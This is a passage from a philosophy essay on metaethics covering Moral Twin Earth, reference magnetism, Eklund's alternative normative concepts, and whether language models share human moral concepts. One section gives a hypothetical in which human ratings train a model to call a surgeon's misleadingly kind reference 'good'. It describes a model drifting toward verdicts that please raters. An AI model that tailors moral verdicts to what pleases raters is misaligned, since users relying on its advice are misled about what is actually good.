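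Dunaway and McPherson think a realist should have one theory that explains both the stability of moral words and the instability of words like "water". Someone who says that causal contact fixes the reference of "water" and something else fixes the reference of "right" has described the difference without explaining it. Copp made much the same demand when he asked for a general theory of how predicates get their properties.

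Their theory is reference magnetism, which holds that some properties, called magnets, are comparatively easy to refer to. David Lewis made the idea prominent in the 1980s, using it to answer a general problem about interpretation. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone first examines it before the year 2100, or if it is blue and nobody does. Everything that people have correctly called "green" so far is also grue, so their past use doesn't show which of the two they mean. Lewis's answer is that green is a more natural property than grue, or in other terms more "elite" or "joint-carving". On his view, a word refers to whatever best balances fitting the word's use with being elite.

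Some invented scores show how this could work for the twins. C and D belong to mostly the same acts, so each fits the other population's use almost as well as its own:

| Candidate | Fit with "right" on Earth | Fit with "R" on Moral Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 9 |
| D | 9 | 10 |

On fit alone, the two words refer to different properties. But if C is more elite than D and gets two extra points, C scores 12 to D's 9 on Earth and 11 to D's 10 on Moral Twin Earth. Both words then refer to C, and the twin who says that the killing is not "R" is mistaken. If D is more elite and gets the extra points instead, both words refer to D and the Earthling is mistaken. H2O and XYZ, by contrast, are both genuine chemical kinds and neither gets extra points over the other, so what "water" refers to depends on which liquid the speakers are in contact with.

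In Golub's community, whose morality is about honour and purity, C might fit the use of "right" only to degree 3, against 10 for preserving honour. C would then need a bonus of more than seven points to outscore preserving honour. A bonus that large would also make C the referent of words that shouldn't refer to it. "Legal", for example, applies to many of the same acts as "right", so a large enough bonus would make it refer to rightness too. A defender can answer that fit includes practical role, which "legal" lacks. That seems a good answer, but it means that practical role explains much of why the honour community's word refers to the same property as ours.

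### Whether moral properties are magnets

Lewis's standard examples of elite properties, such as mass and charge, come from physics. Producing the most happiness is very different from these, and Boyd's vaguely bounded cluster of human goods looks even less like them. A non-naturalist can say that rightness is a basic feature of reality and therefore elite. The naturalists whom Horgan and Timmons attack can't say this, and probably have to rely on importance within a particular field, as species are important in biology but not in physics.

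For ethics, that comes close to Sayre-McCord's moral kinds, and it faces an objection McPherson raised in 2013. What counts as important depends on moral inquiry. If "moral inquiry" just means what moral philosophers do, different properties could regulate it in different places. If it means good moral inquiry, the naturalist must explain what "good" refers to there. Golub defends Sayre-McCord by pointing out that his view appeals to what is in fact the best moral theory, whatever any community takes it to be, and that using our own concepts to say what they refer to isn't objectionably circular. This is fair, but it leaves the question to ethics, since a naturalist who wants one magnet must now hope that one moral theory is best for everybody.

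In Horgan and Timmons's story, D could be just as strong a magnet as C. If they tie, usage determines what the words refer to, and each word again refers to its own property. A realist could argue that C is simpler because it involves a single aim while D involves a list of duties, but a Kantian can also reduce duty to one principle. It would also be odd if consequentialists won the argument about killing one to save several because their property has a shorter definition. Dunaway and McPherson's account explains the stability of moral words *if* there is a single moral magnet, but that is a large further claim.

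They offer a second version of the proposal, for readers wary of this metaphysics, which explains away the apparent stability of moral words. It could say, for example, that people take moral distinctions to be deep, and so treat foreigners' moral words as being about the same thing as their own, whether or not anything in the world gives the words the same reference. Boyd could accept this account, on which the judgement about the twins would reflect our attitude to morality rather than a fact about reference.

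Mark van Roojen gave an earlier reply of this kind in *Knowing Enough to Disagree* (2006). Clarke-Doane cites him for the view that normative properties are especially natural, and Golub says that he places a knowledge condition on normative reference. Together, these views let two communities disagree about a property if each knows enough about it. This account works for the twins, who agree with us about most everyday acts. Golub objects that it fails for the honour community, whose moral beliefs may be almost entirely false. He thinks that whether people refer to wrongness should not depend on how reliable they are about it.

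### What speakers intend to refer to

David Brink's 2001 account avoids Golub's objection because it does not require reliability. On this account, anyone who uses "right" as a moral word intends to pick out whatever makes actions justifiable to other people. "Right" refers to the natural property that in fact does this, and it takes moral theory to find out which property that is. People with a code of honour can have this intention and still be wrong about nearly everything that is justifiable to others.

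Horgan and Timmons object, as they did to Copp, that the notion of interpersonal justifiability is too broad to select one property, since consequentialists and deontologists both claim to say what is justifiable. Golub thinks this disagreement doesn't show that there is no answer, and that if act utilitarianism is the best theory, "right" refers to maximizing utility on both planets. He objects instead that Brink explains why the twins share our concept of rightness by assuming that they share our concept of justification. Brink insists that "interpersonally justifiable" is itself a normative notion that can't be put in descriptive terms, so we still need to know what makes it true that the twins, or the honour community, intend that notion and not some counterpart of it.

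Golub's own view is that practical role settles which concept people have, while moral inquiry settles what the concept refers to. He calls this quasi-naturalism. On this view, "Genocide is wrong" expresses both disapproval of acts that have some property and a belief that genocide has it. A utilitarian disapproves of acts that fail to maximize utility and an egoist of acts against his own interest, but both states of mind fit this general description, so both people mean the same by "wrong". Golub then takes a modest view of reference, on which asking what the twins' word "wrong" refers to is another way of asking which acts are wrong, for them and for us. Someone who thinks that the same features make acts wrong everywhere will answer that the twins' word and ours have the same referent. When she adds that this is objectively so, she expresses an attitude that she maintains even towards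 situations in which she or others would feel differently.

Because this view makes the role alone determine reference, it implies that people can be hugely ignorant of what their own moral words refer to. Golub accepts this, although he finds such ignorance implausible for descriptive words. Small differences in role are also a problem. If similar roles were enough for the same concept, a long series of small differences could link two very different roles, which would then also share a concept. Golub prefers to say that the concept changes whenever the role does, but that people whose roles are close enough can still disagree about a common subject.

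The twins can also use Golub's method. Their moral inquiry leads them to say that both planets' words refer to D, and ours leads us to say that both refer to C. Golub can call this an ordinary moral disagreement in which at most one side is right. He can't offer, and doesn't claim to offer, a standpoint outside both moralities from which to tell which side, if either, is right.

### Eklund's alternative community

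If none of these accounts succeeds, there could be people whose words have the same practical role as ours but a different reference. Eklund calls this scenario *Alternative* and, in his later work, calls the people the Others. Their word "ought", which he writes "ought*", has the same role as ours in deciding what to do, all things considered, but it applies to different acts.

He supposes that a deontological theory is true of what people ought to do and a consequentialist theory of what they ought* to do, and that the Others are about to sacrifice an innocent child for the greater good. We tell them they ought not to. They agree, but add that they ought* to. We reply that what they ought* to do is not what they really ought to do. They agree again, and point out that what one ought to do is not what one really ought* to do. They have said nothing false. Yet as the child dies, we may feel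 that they have missed something, and then we may start to worry that we are the ones who have missed it.

The story resembles Moral Twin Earth but serves a different argument. Horgan and Timmons need readers to judge that the twins mean what we mean, and critics like Merli and Dowell attack that judgement. Eklund grants, for the sake of argument, that the Others mean something else, and asks what follows.

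In his view, it doesn't follow that morality is relative. When a British and an American speaker disagree over whether something is "chips", both can speak the truth, and the facts about potatoes are still objective. Boyd made a similar point in 1988 about communities whose moral words differ in reference, saying that the subject matter of each community's inquiry would still be independent of its theories and beliefs. Eklund agrees with Boyd about this but thinks a realist should still be worried. We and the Others each know our own truths, and acting on them leads us to act in opposite ways. There seems to be a further question about whose concepts to act on.

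### Why the question is hard to state

If we ask which acts are *really* right, the answer favours us, because the acts that are really right are just the ones our word "right" applies to. The answer favours the Others for the same reason when they ask which acts are really right*. Asking which concepts we ought to use doesn't help either, since we ought to use "ought" and they ought* to use "ought*". A review of Eklund's 2017 book *Choosing Normative Concepts* describes a character called Bad Guy who can meet every criticism we make of him with an equally true and perfectly symmetrical criticism of us.

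Another approach states the question without any normative words. Ted Sider has suggested that disputes over whether beauty is objective are really about whether some aesthetic words carve nature at the joints, and one could ask the same about "ought" and "ought*". Eklund replies with an example of two communities that apply "tasty" to different foods. One likes exactly the foods that contain a certain chemical, so its word stands for a more natural property. Nobody would conclude that this community has better taste. Similarly, we could learn that "ought" stands for a more natural property than "ought*" and still not know whether to save the child.

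The example doesn't refute reference magnetism as a theory of reference. If only one highly natural property roughly fits how both we and the Others use our words, the Others' word refers to what ours does, and *Alternative* is impossible. But if magnetism doesn't make *Alternative* impossible, a realist can't then argue from the naturalness of our property that the Others should act as we do.

Eklund sees two ways to respond if *Alternative* is possible. One is to insist that there is a further question but that nobody can state it. Many philosophers would find this hard to accept, and it allows a new scepticism, on which we might know everything about what is right and still have no idea whether it is what matters. The other is to deny that there is a further question. Then some acts are right, others are right*, and that is all. Someone who takes this view can keep caring about what is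 right exactly as before, which Eklund calls the complacent attitude, or can conclude that the question of what is right was less important than it seemed. Eklund thinks the second reaction is clearly more reasonable.

It isn't as clear as he suggests. If someone cares about right acts only because she believes that reality has singled them out, learning about the Others should unsettle her. But many people care about children, promises and suffering for other reasons, and a rival concept gives them no reason to care less. Eklund's target is what he calls the ardent realist, who holds, as he puts it in his 2017 book, that reality itself favours certain ways of acting. He wrote in 2026 that alternative concepts raise many issues and, among other things, cause trouble for this view.

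A defender of Boyd might hope that "right" and its counterparts apply to almost all the same acts. Acts that fall under all of them would then be right in as strong a sense as anyone could want. Eklund allows this, but says that the defender has given up the spirit of her theory, because she now cares most about what every word with the role must apply to. By her own standards, what our own word applies to is now unimportant.

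### Whether a theory of reference could help

The ardent realist could escape by showing that *Alternative* is impossible. It would be impossible if Referential Normativity were true, the thesis that words with the same role must have the same reference. In *Reply to Critics*, Eklund explores this way out without endorsing it, and gives two reasons why it may not be enough. First, there may be many slightly different roles, each of which fixes a different referent, so that the problem returns for concepts whose roles are not quite the same. Second, roles might fix reference for an irrelevant reason. If a capricious god decreed that all words with the role of "right" apply to the same acts, *Alternative* would be impossible, but the decree would not make those acts worth choosing.

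McPherson (2020), in *Ardent realism without referential normativity*, concludes that a role-based theory of reference does nothing to secure ardent realism, and that the realist can meet Eklund's challenge without one. David Plunkett similarly objects that such a theory doesn't explain why what our concepts refer to is important. Eklund replies that ruling out the Others may be necessary even if it isn't sufficient, and that if it doesn't help at all, that counts against ardent realism.

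Stephanie Leary thinks Eklund conflates what exists with how words refer to it. Her solution concerns only what exists. The realist can explain what makes a property normative, or can treat normative privilege as a basic notion that needs no definition. Rightness has this privilege and rightness* lacks it, whatever anyone's words refer to. The story of the capricious god somewhat supports her, since the problem in it is with the acts, not the words.

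Eklund worries that the Others have a counterpart of "privileged" as well, and that rightness* is privileged*. Leary's realist can accept this and say that being privileged* is of no importance. She is stating what she believes in the only words she has. Whether this counts as an answer depends on what she was asked to do. If her view only has to be coherent and possibly true, it seems to be both. If she also has to put it in terms that the Others could not echo, she can't, but it isn't obvious why a truth about value should have to be expressible in that way. Lau usefully distinguishes the theoretical question of which concepts have the property of being privileged, to which Leary has a reply, from the practical question of which concepts to choose.

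Preston Werner (2022) tries to restate the question of which concepts are right, ours or the Others', so that its answer is neither trivial nor impossible to put into words. He borrows David Chalmers's idea that colour experience presents redness as a simple quality spread over the surface of an apple, as it might have been in Eden. Werner calls a representation edenic to the extent that it mirrors the quality and structure of what it represents. Moral experience has its own character too. When someone sees a child in danger, for example, helping seems to be demanded of her. We can attend to this sense of demand and ask whose concepts stand for a property that really is as the experience presents it.

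This is an ingenious way to point at something without using "ought". It works best if the Others have the same experience, because both sides can then point at the same thing and ask whose word matches it. If their experience differs, the two sides may again be asking different questions. There could also easily be no property that resembles the experience, as most scientists would say about the redness of Eden's apples. Ardent realism would then be false, though we would at least understand the view.

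### Williamson, Clarke-Doane and a traveller who knows both truths

A recent exchange concerns how much any of this matters to someone making a decision. In *Good as Usual* (2025), Timothy Williamson argues that realism about value follows easily from ordinary metaphysics. On his view, properties are plentiful, so every normative predicate has a corresponding property, and in normative talk we often say things that are true independently of our minds and that we know. He considers an argument from Sharon Street, who imagines communities whose different attitudes give the word "good" different referents and says that there is no independent standard for judging whose sense is better. According to Clarke-Doane's 2026 comments, Williamson replies that both groups can still state mind-independent truths and may still disagree over whose distinction is more natural.

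Clarke-Doane thinks all this is correct but leaves out what realists wanted. His visitor to Moral Twin Earth knows what she ought to do, what she ought-twin to do, and what the words mean, but she still has to decide which to do. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that she ought to kill the one to save the five, that it is rational and good, and that she ought to be guided by "ought". But she equally ought-twin to be guided by "ought-twin". Eklund has argued that this is in effect the challenge he raises in his own book.

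Clarke-Doane considers several replies Williamson might make. One is that people can know what they ought to do without being moved by it. This doesn't help, because the visitor is willing to act but doesn't know what to act on. Williamson might instead give up his view that properties are plentiful, and deny that there is any such thing as what the visitor ought-twin to do. Clarke-Doane finds this awkward, and says the visitor could still wonder whether to be guided by the one remaining normative property.

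He thinks the most fundamental reply is that the two questions are the same, so the visitor has already settled what to do if she knows what she ought to do. He answers with a dilemma about "settles". If settling is a fact about her knowledge, there is also a fact about what settles-twin the matter, and she has to choose between the two. If "settles" expresses a practical commitment, the regress stops, but then something other than knowledge has closed the question. He concludes that only noncognitivists avoid the problem, because they explain thinking that one ought to do something in terms of deciding to do it.

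Clarke-Doane's argument may prove too much, because similar reasoning would suggest that logical knowledge is inadequate. In a story by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but refuses to draw the conclusion until Achilles adds a premise saying that it follows. The tortoise can still refuse however many premises Achilles adds. Few people infer that logical knowledge is inadequate. They say that a reasoner has to draw the conclusion at some point, and that no extra truth can replace doing so. A realist can say the same about the visitor. Knowing that she ought to act commits her to intending to, but she has to form the intention herself. Clarke-Doane does establish that this last step is not a matter of learning something more. Someone who understood "ought" only as the name of a property would not know how to take that step.

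He also doubts that we need normative knowledge at all to decide what to do. To save a drowning child, a person needs to know that the child is drowning, that she can help, and that the child will die if she doesn't. She doesn't need to check whether helping has the property of being good. Bernard Williams called this sort of extra thought "one thought too many".

If Clarke-Doane is right, a word's role in deliberation matters to a decision, and its referent hardly does. A person who decides for herself may be able to ignore the referent, but that is harder for someone who relies on a stranger's advice. If a twin tells a newly arrived Earthling that an unfamiliar practice is "R", and "R" refers to D, the Earthling has learned that the practice conforms to duty as the twins understand it. She hasn't yet learned whether it is right, even if the twin is honest, well informed, and moved by her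 own judgement just as the Earthling would be by hers.

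## Causal history: a language model compared with the twins

Many people now take moral advice from language models, programs that developers train to produce text. A mother might ask one whether it would be wrong to read her daughter's messages, and get a sensible answer. The word "wrong" turns up in most of the places where she would use it, but she can't tell from this whether it has the same meaning. Horgan and Timmons discuss people, not machines, so applying Moral Twin Earth to her case takes further argument.

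Suppose that a model has a usage match with people, meaning that its output agrees with human speech in how it applies moral words and reasons with them. Such a model compares with the twins as follows:

| | The twins | A language model with a usage match |
|---|---|---|
| First-order verdicts | Like ours on most everyday acts, but not where C and D come apart | Largely like ours |
| Practical role | Like ours, by stipulation | In question |
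| Regulating property | D instead of C, by stipulation | In question |
| Historical link to our speech | None | Descends from it through the training text |
| Internal make-up | Like ours, apart from stronger guilt and weaker sympathy | A network of numerical weights |

A language model differs from the twins because it is an actual program, and nobody can stipulate its practical role the way Horgan and Timmons can stipulate the twins'. A reader who takes a model's "good" to be our word may just be responding to the model's familiar verdicts, which would make her reaction weak evidence about anything else.

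Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, denies that current models intend to do what is right. On Lu's view, a model that refuses to help with a harmful plan is only following constraints that engineers imposed, and its apparent ethics belongs to them. But the origin of a disposition can't settle whether a model has this intention, since parents also instill children's first moral habits through reward and punishment. Beyond habit, Lu requires the ability to work out and revise one's own moral principles, which is more than the twins' practical role requires.

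Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, draws a more useful distinction between responding to norms and owning them. A system responds to norms if it adjusts and repairs its contributions when people object. It owns them if it treats its claims as commitments for which others can hold it to account. Leighton thinks language models respond to norms without owning them. If so, they have at most part of the practical role, because blaming and accepting blame seem to require owning norms.

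The difference in material matters less, as Horgan and Timmons's example of silicon Martians suggests. But the Martians' minds are organized the same way as ours, and we can't assume this about a language model.

### What regulates a model's "good"

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, describe how a model learns to predict text, and Lu describes how people's ratings then steer it towards answers they prefer. In outline, the training goes like this:

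1. Developers gather an enormous amount of human writing and divide it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words.
2. The model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next.
3. A training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the error would have been smaller.
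4. After a great many repetitions, people rate the model's answers to questions, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings.
5. Further training adjusts the weights so that the model's answers get higher scores from the reward model.

On Boyd's theory, goodness regulates a model's use of the word "good" only if it tends, over time, to make the model's sentences containing the word more nearly true of goodness. Text prediction meets this condition indirectly at best, because training rewards a model for matching the text, whether or not the writer was right. For example, when the text is a slaveholder's diary, the model does better in training if it predicts the slaveholder's excuses.

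Still, if Boyd is right about people, goodness has some influence on what they write, and a model that predicts their writing well will pick up much of the truth in their usage. Children also learn much about goodness from other people, and Boyd counts teaching and deference among the mechanisms that fix reference. But a child also meets the people her actions help or hurt, and through sympathy she can learn that her teachers were mistaken. A model that learns by predicting text can correct a common moral error only to the extent that somebody has already criticized it in writing.

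Ratings could introduce a different regulator. Suppose that raters prefer verdicts that favour considerate acts. This usually does no harm, because considerate acts are usually good. Now suppose a user describes a head of surgery who wrote a colleague a warm reference and left out several botched operations because the colleague had a family to support. The model produces two answers. In the first, the reference was good because it was kind to someone in trouble. In the second, it wasn't good, because future patients will suffer for it. The raters prefer the first, gentler answer.

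An example with invented numbers shows what this could do. The model judges 1,000 descriptions of acts. In 900, the act is either both considerate and good or neither, and the model always gets these right. In the other 100, the act is one but not the other. Before the ratings, the model's verdicts match goodness in 60 of these cases and considerateness in 40. Afterwards, they match goodness in 5 and considerateness in 95.

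| | Verdicts true of goodness | Verdicts true of considerateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ratings | 960 | 940 |
| After the ratings | 905 | 995 |

During this stage, the model's verdicts about what is "good" become more accurate as judgments of considerateness and less accurate as judgments of goodness. If Boyd's condition applied to this stage alone, the model's "good" would refer to considerateness, and its statement that the surgeon's reference was "good" would be true. But a user who took "good" in her own sense would wrongly conclude that the reference was good.

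Another interpretation is that the word still refers to goodness and the model's verdict is false. Boyd's account permits this because it allows for imperfect regulation. The model may still produce sentences such as "Considerate acts aren't always good" and give sensible reasons for them. These sentences are true if "good" refers to goodness and false if it refers to considerateness. The raters were also using "good" in the ordinary way when they misjudged the surgeon. It seems more natural to say that the model learned their mistake than that its word "good" now refers to considerateness.

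Boyd's definition doesn't clearly favour either description. He wrote it for communities of people, and it doesn't settle whether a model is a user of words in its own right or part of the community that trained it.

### Whether a model inherits the reference of our words

If a model belongs to our linguistic community, its words may refer to what ours refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) defend a cautious version of this view in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student, Luke, who reads the same sentence in an article and sends it to a friend. Luke's message is false, since Gödel proved this, and Luke knows nothing else about Peano. But the message is still about Peano, because Luke got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. The ants' trail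 has no such history, so it isn't about anyone.

Critics of language models object that a model receives only strings of symbols, and that nothing in a string determines what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings have histories connecting them to things in the world, whether or not the model has access to those histories. They think the central question is whether a model belongs to the community, as Luke does. They take its ordinary-looking conversation as some evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have a decisive argument.

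Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They propose that a system can denote whatever is the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training, even if the system has no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote this passage in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) and object that millions of people are named Muhammad, so if a famous boxer is the dominant source, a model's "Muhammad" will refer to him even in a message about another man's credit score. Moral words seem to raise the same problem. Much of the English text that contains "right" is about directions, correct answers or legal claims, so the proposal needs some way to separate out the moral uses before their source can be identified.

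If a model does inherit reference, we reach a different result in the surgeon's case than when we apply Boyd's condition to the ratings alone. Luke's name keeps its referent even though his one substantive belief about Peano is false. In the same way, the model's "good" would keep our referent however strongly the raters favoured considerateness, and its verdict on the surgeon's reference would be false. But we would still need to know what our "good" refers to. If it refers to Boyd's cluster, so does the model's. If Horgan and Timmons are right that moral judgements are commitments that don't represent properties, there is no referent to inherit, and a model could make moral judgements only by having commitments of its own.

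Leighton points out that causal theorists also have to explain how the connection with the world survives as content passes from people who perceive things to speakers, then to texts, and then to statistical training.

### The intention to use a word as others do

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main objection is that picking up a word isn't enough to join a chain of use. They cite Kripke, who says that someone who hears a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition.

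Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the objection with a case about an ambiguous word. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. It is a baseball bat, and everyone else can see this, so they assume she means the baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to say that her statement is false. If it is false, her intention helped determine what "bat" meant. They argue that a language model has no such intentions, or at most the intention to predict tokens.

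Mandelkern and Linzen agree that reference may require some intention, but only a minimal one. Luke can't need to intend to refer to whoever fits his beliefs, because the person who fits them is Gödel, and Luke isn't referring to Gödel. He may need an implicit intention to use the name as his community does, which even a small child could have. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model can have such an intention.

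Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept that implicit attitudes are enough, but say that models can't have suitable ones. One of their reasons is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the word stands for an animal or for sports equipment. This is true of the vector the model starts with, but later layers change it in response to the surrounding words, so "bat" has different effects in a sentence about caves than in one about baseball. The shared starting vector doesn't show whether the resulting states could amount to intentions, which is a harder question.

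Mandelkern and Linzen end with the example of Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to exchange messages with people outside. Most people would probably say that he refers to Peano when he writes about him, which is good evidence that someone can refer to things despite extreme isolation. But Izzy sends messages like "Get me out of here!" and presumably intends people to understand them, so his case doesn't show that a system could refer without any intentions.

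According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discuss this view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* and stress that it doesn't require consciousness or intelligence. If interpretationism is correct, a model could intend to use "good" as we do simply because attributing that intention to it explains its conversation well.

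Others look for a kind of meaning that doesn't require the model to have intentions. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's uses of names belong to human chains of communication, but argues that its output can still have meaning and truth-value. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Lederman and Mahowald compare a model's output to a photocopy, which gets its meaning from the original. The analogy is imperfect, because a model also produces sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald find a harder problem when a model introduces a new name for a new thing, since no earlier text could have given the name that referent. This problem doesn't arise for "good", which is an old word.

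Derived meaning would let a user read a model's "good" as referring to goodness, but it wouldn't show that the model has the concept. A photocopied sermon can be about sin although the photocopier has no concept of sin. Mandelkern and Linzen also distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers, and they discuss only the first question.

Another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's arguments resembles Putnam's story. If people had written the same texts in English*, a language with English grammar but wildly different meanings, a model trained on them would plausibly end up with exactly the same weights and produce the same output. This is a reasonable objection to Lederman and Mahowald's claim that models are causally sensitive to whether text is intelligible, but it doesn't show that the output has no meaning. Someone who accepts Putnam's verdict about the speakers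 of 1750 can also accept that two identical models might refer to different things because they learned from different communities.

The twins write that killing one person to save several isn't "R", so a model trained on their books would probably give different advice about the killing than one trained on ours. If each model's words inherit their referents from the books it was trained on, the causal theory implies that both models' advice could be true. But the judgement that we disagree with the twins suggests that at most one model's advice is true.

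### Concepts shared through a common tradition

History matters even more on Laura and François Schroeter's account of shared concepts. Their *Semantic Deference versus Semantic Coordination* (2016) compares two models of what it takes to share a concept. On the matching model, two people share a concept only if they have the same criterion for identifying what it refers to. On the binding model, which the Schroeters favour, sharing a concept depends on a causal and historical relation between the two people's thoughts.

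This relation holds within a person and between people. When someone reasons about water, her successive thoughts strike her as obviously about one topic. Memory connects them with her earlier thoughts, and conversation connects them with other people's. These links form a tradition that, as a whole, normally has a single referent, which each thought inherits.

The Schroeters object to the matching model mainly because it makes concepts too fragile. Putnam relies on experts to identify elms, while the experts have methods of their own, so on that model they and Putnam have different concepts. Moral concepts would be especially unstable, because people disagree about almost every test for what is right. The Schroeters add in *Metasemantics and Metaethics* that a person can become cynical and lose the motivation that used to go with her moral judgements without losing her competence with moral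 words. On the binding model, people can share the concept of rightness however much their tests and motives differ.

Schroeter and Schroeter (2009), in *A third way in metaethics*, rejected the assumption that competence with a phrase like "the right thing to do" depends on a determinate conceptual role. They proposed instead that a competent speaker takes part in a shared practice of inquiry with the term. Schroeter and Schroeter (2018), in *Keeping track of what's right*, argue that core moral concepts have the same features that allow concepts of objects and natural kinds to represent things, which gives them some reason to treat "right" like a natural kind term such as "elm".

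On the binding model, we share no concepts with people on Putnam's Twin Earth, because no causal link of the right kind connects us with them. The same must be true of Moral Twin Earth, so the Schroeters have to say that "right" and "R" express different concepts, even though they play the same practical role. On their view, even a perfect duplicate of a person, living on a duplicate planet across the galaxy, wouldn't mean what she means by "right", which they admit is counterintuitive. They reply that ordinary judgements about whether people share a concept depend on many pragmatic factors, and that we should choose a theory for what it explains.

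This makes our disagreement with the twins hard to explain. Elliott and Isserow's explanation seems to depend on a shared concept of a reason, but on the binding model we can't share any concept with the twins. The disagreement would then probably have to be a clash of attitudes.

A language model has the historical link that the twins lack. Its use of "good" comes from billions of human uses of the word, and people argue with its answers every day. If history determines whether a concept is shared, a model may be closer to us than the twins are, even if its "good" plays a much less similar practical role.

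But a causal link with our speech can't be enough, since a parrot that learns to squawk "good" from its owner has one too. The Schroeters' relation connects elements of thought, and they describe how these appear to a thinker's conscious attention. So a model would need thoughts, and perhaps consciousness, to stand in that relation. It would also have to take part in inquiry. According to *Concepts as shared regulative ideals*, concepts set ideals for the practices in which people participate. Text prediction rewards a model for matching its training text, and ratings reward it for pleasing its raters, so neither directly rewards it for being right about what is good. Pock and colleagues also note that a model learns and writes in strictly separate phases, whereas people learn as they use their concepts. They add that text from models increasingly ends up in the training data of later models.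 This gives models a small part in the tradition, though not clearly as inquirers.

A shared tradition doesn't always preserve reference either. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland, and a persistent mistake turned it into the name of an island. A model's "good" might likewise come to refer to considerateness if developers, raters and users came to treat considerateness as the standard for correcting the model's use of the word. As long as they still treat its praise of the surgeon's reference as a mistake about what is good, the binding model gives no clear reason to think that what the word refers to has changed.

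### What a different regulator leaves open

Horgan and Timmons's readers disagree with the Schroeters about the twins, but neither side requires a shared regulator for a shared moral concept. The Schroeters give most weight to a common tradition, while the readers' judgement suggests that a shared practical role matters. So if we learned that considerateness regulates a model's "good", it wouldn't follow that the model lacks our concept. To conclude that it does, a critic would need something like the causal theory, which is false of moral words if the readers are right about the twins.

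The twins don't show that a model shares our concept, because the model's moral terms may lack the practical role that the twins' terms have. Anyone who agrees with Dowell that the readers' judgement is no evidence about meaning can't use the twins even to answer the critic. They would need a theory such as the Schroeters' to show that speakers can share a concept when different properties regulate their use of it.

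## Conceptual role: whether matching usage is enough

When the mother asks whether it would be wrong to read her daughter's messages, a model and her sister might both answer that it would, unless she has reason to think the girl is in danger. Even if a shared role is enough for a shared concept, matching answers don't show that the model has the sister's concept, because a concept's role also includes what a thinker would infer, intend and do in other circumstances.

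Matching usage could fall short of a shared conceptual role in three ways. The model might respond differently in cases that nobody has tried. It might produce its answers by such different means that nothing inside it functions as a moral thought. Or its verdicts might lead only to more text, never to a decision.

### Cases nobody has tried

The girl who has used "ul" only between sentences she accepts might mean "and" or "or" by it, and any finite record of moral talk is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a model has called acts "wrong" exactly when they involved cruelty or betrayal. This usage fits our concept fairly well, but it also fits a rule that applies "wrong" to descriptions containing words like "cruel", "secretly" and "betray", since people tend to use such words when they describe wrong acts. Our concept and this rule give different verdicts on a betrayal described without such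 words, such as "While she was in the shower I opened her phone and copied out the names."

We can partly close this gap by trying more cases, since anyone with access to a model can test it on as many new descriptions as they like. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman did something like this in 2022, reversing models' ethical verdicts by rewording the cases in ways that kept their moral content. Those models' verdicts evidently depended on the wording.

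Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments on six models from 2024 and early 2025. The first used twelve moral scenarios from published research. The models and a group of lay people listed the morally relevant features of each scenario, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a verdict, and named any further information they would want. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. The second experiment used twelve new scenarios that avoided morally loaded language and mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones, and 586 people compared the answers.

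From these comparisons the researchers estimated a score β for each model, with the lay answers fixed at 0. The chance that a rater prefers the model's answer to the lay one is 1/(1 + e^(−β)), so a score of 0 means an even chance and a score of 0.33 means about 58 per cent. These are the scores for picking out the morally relevant features, with the chances they imply:

| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
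|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | No significant difference |
| GPT-o1 | 0.24 (56%) | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | −0.21 (45%) |

Several models did worse on the new scenarios than their results for published scenarios would suggest. The experiments don't show why, because the new scenarios were both unfamiliar and free of moral cues. The researchers also chose the best of several human answers to each scenario, so the models were compared with better answers than a typical lay person would give. Most of the differences are small, and later models may do better.

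The results are even weaker evidence about whether these models have moral concepts. A tired nurse who overlooks the bullying of a patient still has the concept of cruelty. We would have more reason to doubt that she had it if someone pointed out the bullying and she saw no connection with cruelty. On the new scenarios, no model did significantly worse than lay people at giving reasons for the features it had listed, or at drawing a conclusion from them. If a concept's practical role and formal inferences make it the concept it is, a model can have it and still be poor at noticing the relevant features. But the results do show that usage that matches on familiar cases may not match on others.

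### The same answers from different workings

One cash register adds prices by carrying digits and another looks up each total in a stored table, but they always print the same total. A person and a model that agree about what is wrong could likewise reach their answers in different ways, and critics sometimes take this difference to show that the model doesn't mean by "wrong" what the person means.

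On a role theory, a difference in what carries out a thinker's reasoning matters only if it changes the transitions the thinker makes. If a thinker goes from "wrong" to "not permissible", it makes no difference whether neurons, silicon or arithmetic on large tables of numbers carries out the step. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue along these lines that models probably capture important aspects of meaning. Conceptual role depends on how internal states are related to one another, so we can't determine what a model means from its architecture, or infer from it that the model has our concepts.

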